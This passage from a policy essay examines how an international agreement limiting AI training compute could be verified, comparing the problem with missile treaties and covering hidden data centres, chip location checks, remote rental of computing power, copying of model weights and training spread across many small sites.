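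The utility company also has to cooperate, and a government that is hiding a data centre could presumably tell it not to. Sites that generate their own electricity may not appear in its records. Power data are most useful as a second check on satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. If satellites missed 30 per cent of hidden sites and power records missed half, the two together would miss 15 per cent, provided the failures were independent. An owner careful enough to defeat one method would probably try to defeat both, so the real figure would be higher.

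Human sources have the best historical record here, since East Germans revealed the SS-23s. Baker and colleagues note that how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a hidden site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 such people and 18 per cent with 20.

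Whistleblowers are least likely to reveal the small sites that satellites miss, because those sites need fewer staff. A government would also choose staff it trusted, and could punish their families if they talked. The SS-23s had been in Eastern Europe for several years, and many soldiers must have known about them, yet the Americans heard nothing until the governments there had changed.

A challenge inspection could settle a suspicion about a site. The INF Treaty did not include a right to such inspections, and START I's suspect-site visits covered only places on an agreed list. The MIRI draft would let inspectors go to undeclared places, which is a large improvement, but they would still need to know where to go. No right of inspection would have exposed the SS-23s, since nobody suspected that they were there.

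Inspectors could not make up for poor information by visiting every possible site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At START I's rate of 28 short-notice inspections a year, visiting even 10,000 sites would take more than 350 years. An AI inspectorate would need to be much larger and would still have to choose its targets well.

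How quickly inspectors arrive also matters more for small sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 eight-chip servers, which an owner could hardly remove in the hours before a team arrived. A cluster of 100 needs only 13 servers, which would fit in a lorry. The room left behind would have far more power and cooling than it needed, which inspectors should treat as suspicious but not as proof of a violation.

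These methods work best together and on large sites. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would leave a gap in the production records, need as much power as a small city, and depend on hundreds of people keeping quiet. I don't expect any of the methods to reliably find a cluster of 100 chips.

### Are remote sites easier to find?

A remote data centre is probably easier to recognise than one in a city, but may take longer to notice. A 10-megawatt site in a city is surrounded by hospitals, offices and factories, many with similar cooling equipment, whereas the same building in a desert stands alone, with a new road and probably a power line or its own generators. An analyst who sees a photograph of the desert site will want to know what it is for.

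Undeclared sites are hard to find because somebody has to look at the right photograph. American intelligence took two years or more to identify the radar near Krasnoyarsk, even though it was huge and in the middle of Siberia. Searching takes much less work now that a computer can do the first pass over the images. Empty land is easy for such a program to search because the number of false alarms depends mostly on the number of buildings. The analysts who found China's new silo fields in 2021 were also searching remote land, and they did not work for governments.

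Remoteness may make human sources less useful. A site far from any town has fewer neighbours to notice the noise, and its owner can more easily control who comes and goes. But workers have to travel there or live on site, and both leave traces. If the site is underground, satellite images might show only the entrance and the cooling equipment. Seismic sensors can detect machinery below the surface, but somebody has to place them nearby. They can therefore confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search.

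A rule requiring large data centres to be far from cities would make declared sites slightly easier to watch from above, but it would do much less to expose undeclared ones. A government already breaking the agreement by hiding a site would have no reason to obey the distance rule, and an ordinary city building would often hide a small cluster better than a remote site would.

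## Why compute moves differently from missiles

START I's rules for mobile missiles relied on the unstated fact that a missile is in one place at a time. If inspectors counted ten missiles at a base, those ten could not also be somewhere else. An AI chip is also in one place at a time, but the work AI chips do and the models they produce can be in several places at once.

People who call AI compute mobile can mean that an owner can move the chips, that a user can shift work from one site to another, or that anyone with access can copy a model's weights (the file of parameters that training produces). The table compares each with moving a missile to a new base under START I.

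| What moves | Nearest START I rule | Time it takes | What remains at the old site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mobile missile | Notice 24 hours before departure | Up to 25 days | An empty shelter |
| Chips | The same rule, with tighter limits | Days to weeks for a large cluster | Empty racks with power and cooling |
| A workload | None | Seconds to hours | The same chips, doing something else |
| Model weights | None | 80 seconds for a terabyte on a fast link | The original model |

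### Moving the chips

Chips are the closest match to mobile missiles, and in some ways they are easier to control. Removing thousands of them from their racks and installing them elsewhere takes days or weeks, which leaves time to give notice and check serial numbers at both ends. Large batches of chips therefore meet the fourth condition, that the object moves more slowly than inspectors can respond, about as well as missiles did.

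Inspectors also have to be sure they are looking at working chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A better test than reading a sticker is to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside.

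Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that the inspecting side pick chips at random by serial number and ask owners to send them in. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to get the chips to an office in the same country, such as an embassy, which is too little time to bring most smuggled chips back. This should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips. One American research centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

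At the same failure rate, a country with five million chips would replace 22,500 a year, and a dishonest owner could report smuggled chips as broken. The MIRI draft would prevent this by counting broken chips as working until somebody certifies their destruction.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help show where it is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. At the speed of light in optical fibre, each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance.

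Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in five milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres if the signal travelled through optical fibre, or within 750 if it travelled through air, where light is faster. Mainland China is outside both distances.

A slow reply is much less informative, because either distance or a slow network could cause the delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine delays from several servers, including statistical methods that use past measurements to find the most likely location. It calls these methods useful but insufficient on their own. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the result typically identifies only the country, though a nearby server can give a much more precise location.

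Owners could try to defeat the check in several ways:

- They could add delay, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. This cannot place a chip in Singapore if it is in Shenzhen, but it can make the result useless.
- They could use a private fibre line that is faster than the ordinary internet. This can fool a statistical estimate, but not the limit set by the speed of light.
- They could extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem.
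- They could take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

The check also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. This matters less than it would for a missile, since a chip without power is harmless. A diverted chip must eventually respond from the wrong place, fail to respond, or have something else respond for it. A registry can flag a chip that goes too long without responding.

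The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for H100s.

Knowing which country the chips are in would be enough for a rule like New START's, which kept missile bases on national territory. To check that chips are in a particular building, the parties would need a landmark server in or near it. China would be unlikely to trust servers run by an American company, so the two sides would probably have to build and guard them together.

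Location checks also help with the fifth condition, that owners find the burden of being listed acceptable. A chip could delay its responses just enough to hide its exact location while still showing that it is in a permitted region. But an inspector who wants to visit the chip would still need its address.

### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States is starting to use such methods to enforce its export controls. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported advanced AI chips have gone to forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, its supporters secured the last approval they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher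 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The committee's version of the Act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement. Signal-delay checks are one of several options, and "periodic" audits are another. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move the evidence first. She has no legal training, but the point is sound. Under START I, the host country learned which site the inspectors had chosen only after they were due to arrive in the country.

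The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

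On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends data from the customer's servers to Nvidia, and on the two newest generations of chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not give a timetable or explain how it would check locations during audits. Nvidia also had not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

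The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. Even if each were worth two H100s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. American companies have shown that they can track chips, but not yet that they can track most of them, or any owned by a hostile government.

### Shifting the work

Because a data centre can serve users anywhere, an owner could leave every chip in its declared rack and still give the chips' computing power to a company on another continent. Missiles had no equivalent to this remote use, so START I has no rule on it that negotiators could adapt.

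Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale. From October 2023, American rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but did not clearly forbid renting the chips to those companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then grew in nearby countries, where new data centres offered the chips' computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

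A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already at a site can come under the rule if their use changes, and companies already selling this much access have 90 days to get a licence.

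The rule depends on who benefits from the computing, as the tenant rule for counting foreign data centres would. It also counts capacity across linked data centres that share resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting one large contract among several sites of the same operator. But a customer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connect them itself, and each company would see only a customer below the threshold.

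The threshold is also high compared with the MIRI draft's limit. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 750 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days.

The third condition fails when workloads are shifted, because a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. The fourth also fails, because a job can start or stop long before inspectors arrive. To control shifted workloads, inspectors would need contracts, customer records and logs, all of which an owner can falsify. However, remote use helps meet the fifth condition, because owners who can use their chips from anywhere lose much less when an agreement makes them put the chips in somebody else's building.

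### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send it in 80 seconds. The same link could send 27,000 copies in the 25 days that START I allowed for moving a missile.

Copying weights leaves the original in place, which matters more than the speed of copying because nobody can discover a copy by finding that something is missing. Inspectors cannot count the copies either, because a file has no production line or unique serial number as a missile does. A siting rule for weights therefore fails the first, second and fourth conditions.

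The recipient does not need a large site to use the copy. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold this model, and the MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 outside declared facilities.

Such a cluster could serve only a modest number of users at once, far fewer than a large data centre could. Running a million copies of a model as a workforce would still take a great many chips. A stolen copy is most dangerous when a few users can do serious harm with it, for instance by designing a weapon or breaking into computer networks.

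Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest strong security to keep weights from leaving the data centre, and close monitoring of everything that happens there. The data centre would then be a kind of restricted area for the model. These measures would protect against thieves better than against a dishonest owner, who controls the staff, the building and usually the network. They would also have to start before the first copy of the weights left.

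### Training spread over many sites

Training used to be the strongest reason to expect AI to stay at a few large sites. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step. This requires fast connections, which are easiest to provide when the chips are side by side.

Developers can now train across distant sites in two ways. The first is to connect large data centres with very fast private lines. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, across several data centres at once. In November 2025, Microsoft described new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, as parts of one training system. These sites are large and easy to see, so the method mainly weakens any cap on the capacity of a single site.

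The second way is to exchange results much less often. Google DeepMind published the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the same model.
2. It trains its copy on its own share of the data for hundreds of steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved from the starting point, and average these changes.
4. They apply the average to the shared model and start again from there.

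In DeepMind's early tests on small models, eight groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary training and produced a model of about the same quality.

Suppose nine sites with 15 H100s each train a model with 50 billion parameters. If each site processes a million tokens in a step, a step takes about 20 seconds. In ordinary training, each site would have to send about 100 gigabytes every step, which takes a connection of about 40 gigabits a second. If the sites exchange results only every 500 steps and store each number in one byte, each site sends only 50 gigabytes every three hours. That takes about 40 megabits a second, which many office broadband connections provide.

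Together, these nine sites could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 87 days, though each would be too small to count as a covered cluster by itself. The draft treats chips that work together on a task as one cluster, so the run would still be illegal, but that rule would not help anyone find the sites.

This example assumes that spreading out the work loses no efficiency, which is too generous. Chips sometimes have to wait for the network. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. It reported that the chips spent between 83 and 96 per cent of the time computing. Each site's copy of the model also drifts away from the others between exchanges, which makes the average less useful. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites, and there is little public evidence of how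 large it would be for a frontier model. If the two losses together doubled the computing capacity required, somebody would need 18 of these sites instead of nine.

Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind that its developers knew of in March 2026. Volunteers who joined over the internet trained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. That is about eight times as many as the earlier INTELLECT-1 run used (about 6 × 10²²) and half of the MIRI draft's limit, but still hundreds of times fewer than the largest training runs in ordinary data centres.

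Low-communication training means the third condition fails, because a small site may be doing part of a large job. It also makes the second condition harder to meet, because the list has to include much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of about 5,000 chips and conclude that governments should mainly track chips instead of looking for secret data centres.

### Better algorithms and smaller sites

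A siting rule has to specify how large a site must be before it counts. Better algorithms make any size threshold out of date, and estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months. The table applies this range to a capability that requires 10,000 H100s today, assuming that the training run always takes the same time.

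| Halving time | H100s needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5,500 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 8 months | 3,500 | 1,250 | 440 |
| 5 months | 1,900 | 360 | 70 |

A site of 10,000 is near the smallest that satellites can reliably recognise when nobody is hiding it. On any of these estimates, the site would fall well below that size within two years.

Later estimates differ even more. In an informal analysis in December 2025, Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, argued that the computation needed to catch up with an existing model might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, 170 chips would be enough after one year. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as an algorithm, since a developer who catches up may also have better data or learn from the leading model's answers.

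*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) is more encouraging for inspectors. It found that most historical gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones, so progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed. If that continues, a small hidden site will benefit less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

Even at the middle estimate, a fixed limit would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI draft's limit. If the requirement halved every eight months, someone could train an equally capable model within the limit 16 months later, in May 2026. With a halving time of 14 months, it would take until May 2027.

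Missiles also improved, but no discovery shrank an ICBM launcher to the size of a suitcase. Better algorithms gradually undermine the first two conditions because they allow the same work to be done at smaller sites, which are harder to see and harder to find if the owner leaves them off the list. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research could slow this, but research would be harder for inspectors to monitor than buildings.

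### What would still hold chips in place

Supporters of siting rules can reply that the most powerful models still need enormous clusters. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s about four months. This is a good argument for an agreement that restricts only such runs. But today's developers have no reason to hide, so their preference for large sites is weak evidence of what a government would do under a ban. A government that broke the ban could divide those 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each using about five megawatts, and satellites might miss most of them.

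Memory limits how far this can go. In the simplest low-communication methods, every site must hold the whole model and the extra data for training, which together often take about 16 bytes per parameter. The 50-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs around 800 gigabytes for this, and adding the data for each step just about fills 15 H100s. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s at every site. Developers can split a model between sites, but those sites must then exchange data much more often.

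The parties could also limit the connections at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. If the outside link carried ten megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, so inspectors would have some time to notice. A thief could still carry the model out on a pocket-sized drive, which guards would have to look for.

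Such a limit would be less effective against low-communication training. At ten megabits a second, the 50-gigabyte update in the example would take 11 hours to send. But some newer methods send only 1 to 3 per cent of the numbers in an update, in a very compact form. The update might then be about two gigabytes and take less than half an hour. Negotiators would have to tighten the limit as these methods improved, and it would eventually interfere with ordinary customers. It also would not apply at hidden sites, whose traffic could look much like that of a few people watching video.

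The defenders' best argument is that chips remain countable however their owners use them. Splitting 100,000 chips among 20 buildings may hide them from satellites, but it leaves the same gap in the manufacturers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. Tracking chips from the factory would therefore still work even if a violation required fewer of them, although stealing enough in transit would become easier.

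This supports the second condition for new chips, but much less for chips already sold. It also covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether ordinary processors and the graphics cards in gaming computers could be used to break an agreement. If enough of them could be, inspectors would have to track hardware that any electronics shop sells.
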